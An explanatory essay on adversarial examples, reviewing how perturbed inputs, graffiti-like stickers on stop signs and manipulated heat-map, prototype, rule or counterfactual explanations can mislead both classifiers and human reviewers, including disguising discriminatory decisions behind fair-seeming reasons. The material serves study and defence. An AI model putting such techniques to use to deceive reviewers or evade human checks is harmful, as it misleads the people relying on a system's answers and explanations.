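# What an adversarial example must do to deceive both an explainable model and the person reviewing it

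## Adversarial examples, explanations and the person who reviews them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known ones are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that an image classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixel values by amounts people could hardly see, and got the classifier to give wrong labels of their choosing. In one set of illustrations, the classifier labels every altered picture an ostrich.

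In much of the research that followed, people mattered only as observers who might spot the alteration. But a doctor using a diagnostic model, or a bank employee using a credit model, also reads the model's answer and often an explanation of it. This person is the *reviewer*. An alteration too faint to see can still fail if it produces an absurd answer. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) asked what an attack needs to deceive the reviewer. They developed their framework further in a longer journal article, *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning* (2025).

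### The standard definition

In the usual definition, as Vadillo and colleagues give it, an adversarial example is an input altered in a way that changes the model's *label*, the class it predicts. People do not notice the alteration, or *perturbation*, so their view of what the input shows stays the same.

The standard example of an adversarial image comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers added a pattern of very faint noise, the label became "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's own scale, which is roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and anyone who compares the two pictures sees the same panda in both.

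Finding such a perturbation is an optimisation problem. Write x₀ for the original image (a long list of pixel values), δ for the perturbation (a list of the same length) and x = x₀ + δ for the altered image. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x₀ + δ) = l

Here f is the classifier and ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation; the altered pixels must also stay within the range that an image allows. The other common form, which appears in the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), fixes how large the perturbation may be and then does as much damage as possible within that limit:

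maximise L(f(x₀ + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The *true class* of the input is y, and L is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the model's output moves away from y. The limit ε stands in for the first condition of the definition, and the loss stands in for the second. In the panda example, the limit applied to each pixel value separately.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough by using a model that only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker moves every pixel value by ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the total. If there are n pixel values and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though each value changes by only ε. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and the panda's limit of 0.007, the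 total rises by 7. Random noise of the same strength changes the total very little, because its effects mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. The success of such a simple method is decent evidence for that.

In practice, adversarial perturbations also reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the resulting digits, but 51% were still classified correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed against a particular model, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

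However, a size limit is only a rough proxy for what people notice. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25 per pixel, a quarter of the way from black to white, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. They justified the large limit by pointing out that people can read such digits without difficulty, but a reader can still see a 3 and notice that the picture has been altered. The first condition therefore combines two requirements, that nobody notices the perturbation and that nobody changes their mind about the class, and an attack can meet only the second.

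### What the attacker wants and knows

A *targeted* attack aims for one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label. The panda attack was untargeted because it only pushed the output away from "panda", and the resulting label happened to be "gibbon". Most attacks compute a perturbation for one input at a time, but some compute a single *universal* perturbation that works on many inputs.

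In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which way to push each pixel. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a model that a cloud provider hosts for its customers. Black-box attackers can estimate the right direction from many queries, or they can attack a substitute model of their own and hope that the same examples deceive the target. When Szegedy and colleagues exchanged adversarial examples among six digit classifiers, the error rate on a model other than the intended one ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Explanations are also open to black-box attack. In *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, Williams and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to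 place semi-transparent coloured circles on medical and natural images.

*Digital* attacks edit the file that goes into the model. *Physical* attacks, the subject of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), change something in the world, such as a printed sign or a sound from a loudspeaker, so the perturbation must still work after a camera or microphone records it. The panda image would probably work poorly as a physical attack because, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), its perturbation has only a limited ability to mislead the model after geometric changes to the picture.

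### Four kinds of explanation

Here, an *explanation* is whatever the system shows to justify one label for one input. Other methods summarise a model's behaviour as a whole, but they are of little use to a reviewer deciding a single case. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation by their form.

A *heat map*, also called a saliency or attribution map, scores each part of the input by its importance for the label. On the panda photograph, it might be bright over the black eye patches and the ears and dark over the background.

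A *prototype* explanation compares the input with stored examples of the predicted class, or with parts of them. For example, an image is labelled a panda because the animal's face resembles the face in a stored picture. Some classifiers compute the label from these comparisons, so the explanation is part of the decision rather than something a separate method produces afterwards.

A *rule* is an if-then statement, and suits inputs whose features people already understand. A credit model might show the rule "if income is below 20,000 and the applicant has missed two payments, reject."

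A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have to differ for the label to change. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan application that the lender would have accepted if the applicant had earned more.

Heat maps have attracted the most attacks, so it helps to know how the simplest one works. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write it as

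g(f, x) = ∇ₓ f(x)

which is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. In plain words: change one pixel value by a tiny amount, leave all the others alone, and measure how far the score for "panda" moves. Do the same for every pixel, and colour each one by the size of the movement it caused. (In practice a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training relies on, delivers all these sensitivities at once.) Take a toy picture with three pixels, a, b and c, and a score of 3a − 2b + 0.1c. The sensitivities are 3, −2 and 0.1, so the map is brightest at a, somewhat dimmer at b and almost dark at c.

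In the toy case the heat map is the same for every picture, but in a neural network the sensitivities depend on the picture, so a perturbation can change the heat map as well as the label. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar calculation for the panda attack. They took the gradient of the loss instead of the score, kept only its sign at each pixel, and moved every pixel by ε in that direction.

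A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each part of the input, which is different from how much that part contributed to the score. Other heat maps assign each part a share of the score, and the shares add up to the whole. Many of these maps estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to split a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

### What the reviewer can compare

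Vadillo and colleagues point out that the standard definition of an adversarial example takes account of human judgement only with regard to the input. The panda attack fully meets that definition, but it fails when a person sees the label. The picture shows a panda, the label reads "gibbon", and the 99.3% confidence makes the error look worse. The perturbation is still invisible, but the output reveals the attack. An explanation can also reveal it, for instance by highlighting a patch of background as the reason for "gibbon".

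How absurd an output looks depends on who is reading it. Vadillo and colleagues also altered a chest X-ray of a patient with Covid-19 so that a classifier labelled it "normal". A layperson has no way to tell that the label is wrong, but a radiologist may.

Vadillo and colleagues use five symbols to distinguish the model's output from the person's judgment. The table applies them to the panda picture. Goodfellow and colleagues published no explanations for that picture, so the reasons in the table are invented.

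| Symbol | Meaning | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | the model's label | panda | gibbon |
| h(x) | the reviewer's own classification | panda | panda |
| y | the true class | panda | panda |
| A_f(x) | the explanation that the system shows | heat map bright on the eye patches | depends on the model and the attack |
| A_h(x) | the reviewer's own reasons | white face, black ears and eye patches | the same |

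Neither the model nor the reviewer has access to the true class y when classifying an input x. This hardly matters for a picture of a panda, because almost anyone's classification h(x) will match y. But competent people sometimes get the class wrong in medical diagnosis, or when judging whether a sentence is friendly or sarcastic, and then h(x) differs from y. Vadillo and colleagues assume, unless they say otherwise, that the reviewer knows the task and classifies correctly.

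An explanation *supports* a class if it shows reasons that characterise that class, whether or not the reviewer relied on the same reasons. For example, a heat map that highlights the panda's black legs supports "panda" even if the reviewer recognised the animal by its face.

Now suppose the label on the screen is "gibbon". If the heat map still highlights the eye patches, A_f(x) supports the true class and contradicts the label. If the system instead displays stored pictures of gibbons as the closest matches, A_f(x) supports the wrong label, and the reviewer can catch the error only by comparing those pictures with the photograph. A heat map that highlights the whole animal could seem to support either class because, as Vadillo and colleagues note, a common criticism of heat maps is that they show which parts of the input mattered but not how the model interpreted them. Which of these combinations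 deceives a reviewer depends on the reviewer's expertise and on whether there is time to look.

An attacker may also leave the label "panda" in place and change only the explanation, A_f(x). For explainable models, the term "adversarial example" must therefore cover any input deliberately altered to produce a wrong label, a wrong explanation or both. Explanations can also help the attacker by revealing which features matter to the model. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues, 2025) surveys this misuse along with attacks on explanations themselves.

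The notation is weak because it gives no formula for "supports" or "matches". Vadillo and colleagues concede that full agreement between two explanations is unlikely and hard to define formally. An attack algorithm has to optimise something measurable, such as the distance between two heat maps. Even when that distance is small, only a test with people can establish that a person would accept the explanation.

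### Altered inputs and altered models

The attacks described so far leave the model as its owner built it, but others tamper with it. In *poisoning*, as NIST describes it, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data, or interferes with the model's parameters directly. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally unless an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer that the attacker planted. Backdoor attacks usually require control over both the training data and the later inputs.

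The results of a backdoor and an adversarial example can look identical to a reviewer. Baniecki and Biecek list backdoors that change the label but keep the explanation, and others that change the explanation but keep the label. An altered input can do either to an untouched model. The two attacks differ in the access the attacker needs. Of the ten common attacks on explanations in Baniecki and Biecek's survey, only the adversarial example changes nothing except the single input under review. This discussion covers attacks of that kind, where the label and explanation the reviewer sees are what the unaltered system computes for the input it received.

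## Which mix of label and explanation can deceive which reviewer

When a reviewer sees an input and a label but no explanation, three classifications matter: the model's label f(x), the reviewer's own classification h(x) and the true class y. Vadillo and colleagues sort the ways these can agree into four patterns.

| Who is right | In symbols | What the reviewer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewer | f(x) = h(x) = y | the label matches their own view |
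| Only the reviewer | f(x) ≠ h(x) = y | the label contradicts their own view |
| Only the model | h(x) ≠ f(x) = y | the label contradicts their own view |
| Neither | f(x) ≠ y and h(x) ≠ y | a match if both make the same mistake, otherwise a contradiction |

The reviewer does not know y, so they can judge only from the right-hand column. A match can mean that both are right or that both have made the same mistake, and a contradiction does not show which one is wrong.

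An ordinary adversarial attack (type A.0.2) takes an input that the model and the reviewer both classify correctly and makes only the model misclassify it. The perturbation is too faint to change the reviewer's classification, h(x), so the model's new label contradicts it. According to Vadillo and colleagues, the attack can still succeed if the reviewer cannot correct the mistake or control its consequences. For example, an altered traffic sign causes a serious accident only if the driver of an autonomous car does not take over quickly enough.

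*Human error confirmation* (type A.0.4) starts from an input that the reviewer gets wrong and the model gets right. Suppose a doctor overlooks a tumour on a scan and the model reports it. The contradiction gives the doctor a reason to look again. If an attacker alters the scan so that the model reports no tumour either, then f(x) = h(x) ≠ y and that reason disappears. The attacker has to anticipate the doctor's mistake, but doesn't have to persuade the doctor of anything. With only two possible labels, "tumour" and "no tumour", an attacker could confirm all of the doctor's mistakes by reversing the label on every scan. But this would also contradict all of the doctor's correct readings, and the doctor would probably soon stop using the model.

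### Adding the explanation

A reviewer who also sees the model's explanation can compare it with their own reasons. Vadillo and colleagues write A_f(x) ≈ A_h(x) when the two agree, and A_f(x) ∼ c when the model's explanation supports a class c. They write ≉ and ≁ for the opposites.

A reviewer can disagree with an explanation even when it supports the right class. Suppose a bank's model correctly rejects a loan application because the salary is too low, but the explanation reads "the applicant is too young." Banks sometimes turn people down for being too young, so the explanation supports the label "reject". But a loan officer who knows the file would disagree with it, because age was not the problem.

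The framework starts from an unaltered input that the model labels correctly and explains well. The reviewer also classifies it correctly, for good reasons, so h(x) = y and A_h(x) ∼ y. The attacker then changes the model's label, its explanation or both. If the label becomes wrong, the explanation can support the wrong label, the true class, both or neither. If the label stays right, the explanation can either agree or disagree with the reviewer's reasons. These possibilities give the following types.

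| Type | Conditions | What the reviewer sees | What could arouse suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | f(x) = y; A_f(x) ≉ A_h(x) | the right label, with reasons they would not give | the reasons, if the reviewer reads them |
| A.1.1 | as A.1, and A_f(x) ∼ y | the right label, with a reason that suits the class but not this case | knowledge of the case |
| A.2.1, supported misclassification | f(x) ≠ y; A_f(x) ≉ A_h(x); A_f(x) ∼ f(x) | a wrong label, with reasons that fit it | the input itself |
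| A.2.2, total mismatch | f(x) ≠ y; A_f(x) ≉ A_h(x); A_f(x) ≁ f(x); A_f(x) ≁ y | a wrong label, with reasons that fit neither it nor the true class | any comparison at all |
| A.3 | f(x) ≠ y; A_f(x) ≈ A_h(x); A_f(x) ∼ y | a wrong label, with the reviewer's own reasons | the label, which does not follow from the reasons |
| A.3 with an ambiguous explanation | as A.3, and A_f(x) ∼ f(x) | a wrong label, with reasons that fit both classes | features that separate the two classes |

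In a plain A.1 attack, a reviewer who checks only the label notices nothing. If the panda photograph keeps the label "panda" but the heat map highlights an empty patch of background, a reviewer who looks at the map will think the model works badly. The attacker may want this, since Vadillo and colleagues list reducing trust in the model as a use of this type of attack.

An attacker who wants people to believe the explanation needs A.1.1. In the loan example, the applicant is told that age was the obstacle and so does nothing about the salary. The same type can make a fair decision look discriminatory by attributing the rejection to religion or race, or hide a discriminatory decision behind a respectable reason. Checking the explanation against the label does not expose the attack, because the two are consistent. To detect it, a reviewer must know the case well enough to see that the stated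 reason does not apply.

Vadillo and colleagues regard supported misclassification (A.2.1) as the most direct extension of the adversarial example to explainable models. Suppose the model labels the panda "gibbon" and the heat map highlights its dark limbs, which a gibbon might also have. The label and the explanation are again consistent, so the reviewer has to recognise the animal in the photograph to catch the error. Anyone who knows what a panda looks like will do so at once. If the class is unfamiliar, the explanation may persuade an unsure reviewer to accept the wrong label.

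In a total mismatch (A.2.2), the image, the label and the explanation all disagree. For example, a panda is labelled "gibbon" and the explanation is about stripes. Vadillo and colleagues say the explanation fits a third class, here "zebra". If the task has only two classes, the explanation can only be one that fits neither. They expect this type to be harder to use unnoticed, and they again list its purpose as reducing trust in the model.

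A.3 changes the label and leaves the explanation alone. The heat map still highlights the panda's eye patches, which the reviewer agrees are the features that matter, and Vadillo and colleagues suggest that this agreement can increase the reviewer's confidence in the model. But those features support "panda" and the label reads "gibbon", so a careful reviewer can see the contradiction. An *ambiguous explanation*, which supports both classes, removes it. One example is a heat map that covers the whole animal. Vadillo and colleagues list A.3 in their summary table only with support for the wrong label, but their stated conditions for A.3 do not require that support, so an attack can meet the conditions and still look absurd to the reviewer.

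The types do not cover every combination either. Suppose the label is "gibbon" and the heat map highlights the panda's black legs, while the reviewer recognised the animal by its face. The explanation supports the true class, but for different reasons from the reviewer's. This case fails the conditions of A.3, which require agreement with the reviewer, and those of A.2.2, which rule out support for the true class. If the legs do not suggest a gibbon, it is not A.2.1 either. In their 2021 text, Vadillo and colleagues ruled out this case by inferring that an explanation that disagrees with the reviewer's good reasons cannot support the true class. Their own type A.1.1 contradicts that inference, since it consists of exactly such explanations. The 2025 article states the two conditions separately, which is more accurate but leaves the case without a name. In practice the reviewer would probably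 treat it like a plain A.3 attack, because the label still contradicts the explanation.

### Eight settings

Whether each of these types can work depends on who the reviewer is and what they use the explanation for. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish eight settings. The table numbers them as in the 2025 article; the 2021 text swaps S6 and S7.

| Setting | Examples | Types that can work | Reason |
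|---|---|---|---|
| S1: nobody can correct the decision in time | autonomous cars, mass content filtering | any attack that changes the label | nobody reads the explanation |
| S2: developers test or debug the model | any task | A.1.1, A.2 (both forms), A.3 | an explanation can justify a wrong label, or hide a bad reason behind a right one |
| S3: the model's decision outweighs the expert's | risk of reoffending, credit risk | the same as S2 | the decision stands, but people still read the explanation |
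| S4: no expertise | banking or malware detection with secret criteria | any | the reviewer has nothing to check the output against |
| S5: medium expertise | difficult diagnoses, economic forecasts | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 | the reviewer wants the model's help, but notices an explanation that fits neither the input nor the label |
| S6: partial expertise | tasks with broad classes and finer subclasses | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 | only the parts that the reviewer knows have to look right |
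| S7: high expertise | ambiguous sentences, pictures of several objects | A.1.1, A.3 with an ambiguous explanation | the reviewer recognises a plain error, so more than one reading must be reasonable |
| S8: the explanation matters more than the label | predicting machine failures, diagnosis, loans | A.1, A.2.1 | people act on the stated reason |

A single task can belong to several settings. Passengers in an autonomous car have no time to study an explanation (S1), but the engineers who built the car may spend days on one to find out why the model made a mistake (S2). A diagnostic model can belong to both S8 and one of the expertise settings, because the treatment depends on the reason for the diagnosis.

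Most of the argument about deception concerns S4 to S7. A reviewer with no expertise cannot tell whether a label is wrong or whether an explanation fits it, so even a total mismatch may pass. A reviewer with medium expertise may be unable to diagnose a skin lesion but still know that the dark spots matter. A heat map that ignores those spots would look wrong to this reviewer, so a total mismatch would not deceive them, but a supported misclassification still could.

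A reviewer with partial expertise limits the attacker differently. Vadillo and colleagues mention someone who can tell a reptile from other animals but cannot tell reptile species apart. An attacker could deceive this person by changing the label to another reptile species, as long as the explanation does not point to fur, but the person would immediately reject the label "dog".

An expert will recognize a plainly wrong label, whatever the explanation. The attacker can instead use an input that allows two answers, such as a photograph of two objects. The model labels the less important object, and the heat map highlights it. Attack A.1.1 can also deceive an expert, because the label is right and only the explanation is misleading.

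The entry for S2 is harder to justify because it includes total mismatch, which developers looking for faults are the people most likely to notice. The entry makes sense if the attacker wants the developers to distrust a good model or to look for the fault in the wrong place. The framework covers attacks that deceive a reviewer about the model as well as attacks that deceive them about the input.

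### What makes an explanation acceptable

The type determines which class an explanation has to support. Convincing explanations look different depending on their form, and Vadillo and colleagues discuss each of the four forms.

The highlighted parts of a heat map must fit the label, be relevant to the task, and be something the reviewer can make out and find meaningful. Many heat maps fail this test even without an attack. After a pilot study for *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) dropped three methods, including the plain gradient, because their maps were too noisy to be useful to people. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can highlight a region that suits it. If any wrong label will do, the attacker can highlight several regions or spread the map evenly, which suits many labels. An even map is more convincing for some labels than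 for others. In one of the X-ray illustrations of Vadillo and colleagues, a map spread over both lungs fits "normal" but would be a poor reason for diagnosing a disease.

To deceive a reviewer, a prototype explanation should show stored examples whose main features the reviewer can also find in the input. Ideally, these features are also typical of the predicted class. If the system also shows the least similar examples, their features should be absent from the input. The attack is easier when prototypes represent parts or general concepts instead of whole objects, because different classes often share parts, such as the pointed ears of many dog breeds. Vadillo and colleagues knew of no attack on prototype explanations designed to account for the reviewer's judgment.

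If the system always picks its examples from the predicted class, changing the label to "gibbon" also brings up pictures of gibbons. The explanation then weakly supports the wrong label, even if the attacker has not manipulated it. The attacker must still make the system pick gibbons that look like the animal in the photograph, which may be impossible if that animal is a panda.

A rule used as an explanation has to lead to the label on the screen, and it should rely on features that the reviewer considers neutral or trustworthy. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a model that uses unethical grounds to predict whether an offender will reoffend, but displays a rule that sounds fair. The evidence for this case is weaker than for heat maps, because the studies they cite alter the model or the system that produces the explanation. They do not show that altering a single input could produce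 the same result.

For counterfactual explanations, Vadillo and colleagues say an attacker might want the explanation to recommend a change that makes no difference, so that a rejected applicant fixes the wrong thing, or to suggest a discriminatory reason. They give no separate condition for acceptance, but presumably the applicant must at least find it plausible that the suggested change would alter the decision.

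### How well the argument holds up

All of this is reasoning about what reviewers would notice. Vadillo and colleagues produced X-ray and photograph examples to illustrate the types, and two outside assessors checked their claims about the X-rays, but they did not test how many reviewers would accept the wrong answer. The examples show that an attacker can produce the intended combination of label and explanation on a real model, but not that the combination deceives people.

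Two studies with participants help fill the gap, although neither tests the framework. Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence score. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. About half the participants judged images from 1,000 everyday categories, and the rest judged dog breeds. In each pool of 450 images, a third were correctly labelled, a third were ordinary misclassifications and a third were adversarial examples.

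On the everyday categories, participants who saw similar pictures did best, averaging 76.1% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM, a common kind of heat map. On dog breeds, similar pictures reduced accuracy to 57.2%, compared with 61.7% for people who saw only the confidence score. A second kind of heat map, made by searching for the regions that most increase the model's confidence, also reduced accuracy, to 56.7%. Two-thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time.

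This fits the framework's account of expertise. When the label is wrong, the similar pictures show something different from what is in the photograph, and a reviewer who knows both subjects can see the difference. A reviewer who cannot tell two dog breeds apart sees a dog next to three similar-looking dogs, so the wrong label seems more plausible. The dog results also suggest that an attacker may not have to control the explanation to deceive reviewers with little expertise, since the attack in this study was an ordinary one that aimed only to change the label.

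But the results have other possible explanations. The averages combine adversarial examples with natural images, so they do not isolate the effect of an attack, and some of the errors came from people rejecting correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably assumed that laypeople know less about dog breeds than about everyday things, but did not measure anyone's knowledge. Breeds also look more alike than everyday objects do, which made the task harder regardless of expertise. The 11 additional expert participants do not show whether knowledge of breeds made the difference, because they were experts in AI, not dogs.

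The other study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), tested explanations in words. It showed more than 200 people answers from an AI system, including wrong answers with explanations written to persuade. People reported trusting these wrong answers almost as much as correct answers with honest explanations. The most effective persuasive explanations imitated experts, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Wrong answers kept more trust on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones, and people with less formal education were more susceptible.

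These findings support the central claim behind A.2.1, that people will accept a wrong answer if the explanation supports it. However, nobody altered the input in this study, so it did not test whether a perturbation can produce an explanation good enough to sustain trust in a wrong answer. The study's explanations could take whatever form persuaded people best, whereas someone who alters an image can only obtain what the explanation method computes from it, such as a heat map, which cannot cite statistics.

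Fan and colleagues also have a separate symbol, which the framework lacks, for the decision a person makes after seeing the model's answer and explanation. Vadillo and colleagues have only h(x), which they normally assume to be correct and fixed. But when an attack on a reviewer works, the reviewer accepts "gibbon" after first thinking "panda" or not knowing what to think. The framework can describe what is on the screen at that point, but it can't represent the change of mind. The assumption also fits S4 poorly, since a reviewer with no expertise has no reliable h(x).

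Vadillo and colleagues write that a highly expert user will "by definition" notice a wrong label or explanation. If expertise is defined that way, ordinary attacks fail against experts by definition, and no experiment could refute the claim. They concede that expertise is difficult to quantify. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure expertise separately, for example with a quiz on unaltered images, and then see whether high scorers reject wrong labels that the explanation supports.

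The lack of a formal measure for "supports" matters most when someone tries to build an attack or evaluate one. For their illustrations, Vadillo and colleagues used an attack that minimises

L = (1 − λ) · L_pred + λ · L_expl

where L_pred measures how far the model's output is from the chosen wrong label, L_expl measures how far the explanation is from a chosen target, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the explanation gets. For a heat map, L_expl is the Euclidean distance between the map that the system produces and the target map. For prototypes, it is the average distance between the input and the chosen training images, which the attack computes from the model's internal representation.

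Whoever chose the target heat map judged in advance that it would be a good reason for "normal", and the attack then tried to match it. If that judgment was wrong, even a perfect L_expl score does not show that the explanation supports the label.

Vadillo and colleagues also say that future work should add the confidence score as a factor, and the results for the dog images support this. On the adversarial dog images, which people found very hard, participants who saw only the confidence score did better than those who also saw an explanation. An attack that gets the label and the explanation right may therefore still succeed or fail because of the confidence score shown with them.

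I would still keep the types, because they rest on comparisons a reviewer can make. I am less sure of the list of what works in each setting, and I would treat it as a set of predictions.

### Two other taxonomies

Other researchers sort the same attacks without the reviewer. Baniecki and Biecek define an adversarial example against an explanation as a changed input x′ for which

g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) and f(x) ≈ f(x′)

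where g is the explanation method. In words, the explanation changes and the prediction stays about the same. This covers A.1 and nothing else. Their list includes wrong labels only for backdoors. Anyone who reads both works has to remember that the same term means different things in them.

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematic overview of attacks on explanations, comes closer to the framework. It distinguishes three classes of attack by what the attacker changes and what they preserve.

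| Class of attack | Label | Explanation | Closest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | altered | preserved | A.3 |
| Prediction-preserving | preserved | altered | A.1, A.1.1 |
| Dual | altered | altered | A.2.1, A.2.2 |

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system, and in how specific the attacker's goal for the explanation is. An untargeted attack moves the explanation as far as possible from the original, while a targeted attack aims for one fixed explanation. In a semi-targeted attack, the goal depends on each input, such as inverting its original heat map so that the bright parts become dark.

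An advantage of this taxonomy is that researchers can measure everything in it just by comparing the explanations before and after the attack. But a reviewer would not always accept the original explanation. If the heat map for the unaltered panda already highlighted the background, an explanation-preserving attack would perfectly reproduce a bad explanation and so fail the conditions for A.3.

Dual attacks include both supported misclassification, where the reviewer sees a convincing answer, and total mismatch, where the reviewer sees nonsense. The explanation can be equally far from the original in both cases. Noppel and Wressnegger suggest that researchers testing a targeted attack use the explanation of another real input as the goal, which guarantees a plausible explanation. Even then, a heat map from a real picture of a gibbon might highlight the top left corner, where that gibbon was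 hanging, but that corner of the panda photograph may be empty.

They also point out a weakness in plain A.3 attacks. When the label changes from "dog" to "cat", the explanation has to account for a different label, so it is natural for it to change too. An unchanged heat map may reassure a reviewer who saw the original, but most reviewers see only one label and one explanation and have to decide whether the two match.

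## Road signs and images seen for a moment

A self-driving car that misreads a road sign acts on the mistake within seconds, before anyone could read an explanation. Vadillo and colleagues regard a wrong label as the attacker's main or only goal in this setting (S1).

Road workers or residents who find a sign suspicious can stop the attack by having the sign replaced before a car reaches it. But they do not have the original for comparison, and they have no reason to look closely at a sign that seems ordinary. The alteration can therefore be visible, as long as it looks like something people would leave alone.

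In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". Anyone can see the stickers and still read the word STOP. The researchers designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which they argued most people expect on signs and ignore. That is plausible, but they did not test it by showing the signs to people. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) treats visible alterations as a weakness, since anyone who inspects the object will notice them. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the sign untouched but requires access to the car.

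### What a physical alteration has to withstand

Unlike the panda perturbation, which had to work on one image file, a change to a road sign has to work in many photographs, taken from different distances and angles and in whatever light there is as the car approaches. The attacker can't control the background. Very faint changes are useless because the camera may not record them, and printers can't reproduce every colour.

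Eykholt and colleagues built these constraints into the quantity that their attack minimises:

λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

As before, δ is the perturbation. M is a mask that confines it to certain areas of the sign, here shaped like graffiti. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and N(δ) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term uses many pictures xᵢ of the sign, some photographed under different conditions and some altered by computer. Tᵢ shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign in each picture. J is the loss for the wrong label y*, "Speed Limit 45", and falls as the classifier's output gets closer to that label. Averaging over the pictures favours stickers that work from many positions. The formula has no term for an explanation, and it accounts for human observers only through the shape of the mask, which the attacker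 chooses by judgement.

The researchers carried out this white-box attack on two classifiers they had trained. In stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at 5 to 40 feet. Against the first classifier, stickers in abstract shapes produced "Speed Limit 45" every time, while stickers designed as written graffiti did so in two-thirds of cases. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 84.8% of those frames. Against the second classifier, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames.

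Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign always filled the frame in the same way. When they cropped more randomly, the average success rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other.

Cropping matters because a car receives a picture of the whole street and needs a *detector*, a model that finds the sign as well as labelling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised the objection in its title, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did work against a detector.

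### Cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models to see whether such results generalise.

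The researchers reproduced three published *hiding attacks*, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. These attacks use stickers meant to stop a car from detecting a sign at all. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers computed the stickers using two public detectors instead. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They ran each combination three times, at 5 miles per hour on top of a car park in afternoon sun.

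The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded in all three for the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for black-box attacks in the original papers. Three slow runs in good light cannot give a precise rate for any one combination, but the overall difference is still large.

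Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason may be how the cars keep track of signs over time. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a detected sign and its position until they have passed it. An attack that makes them detect a nonexistent sign therefore needs to succeed only once, whereas an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it.

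Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects and has ten chances to detect one, and an attack works on each chance with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A hiding attack must work all ten times, so it succeeds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once and almost always succeeds. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for white-box attacks.

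The 84.8% success rate in the earlier drive-by test therefore looks less impressive. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and an attack with that rate would easily control the vote. But a car that stores the first stop sign it detects could stop correctly if the stickers failed in a single frame.

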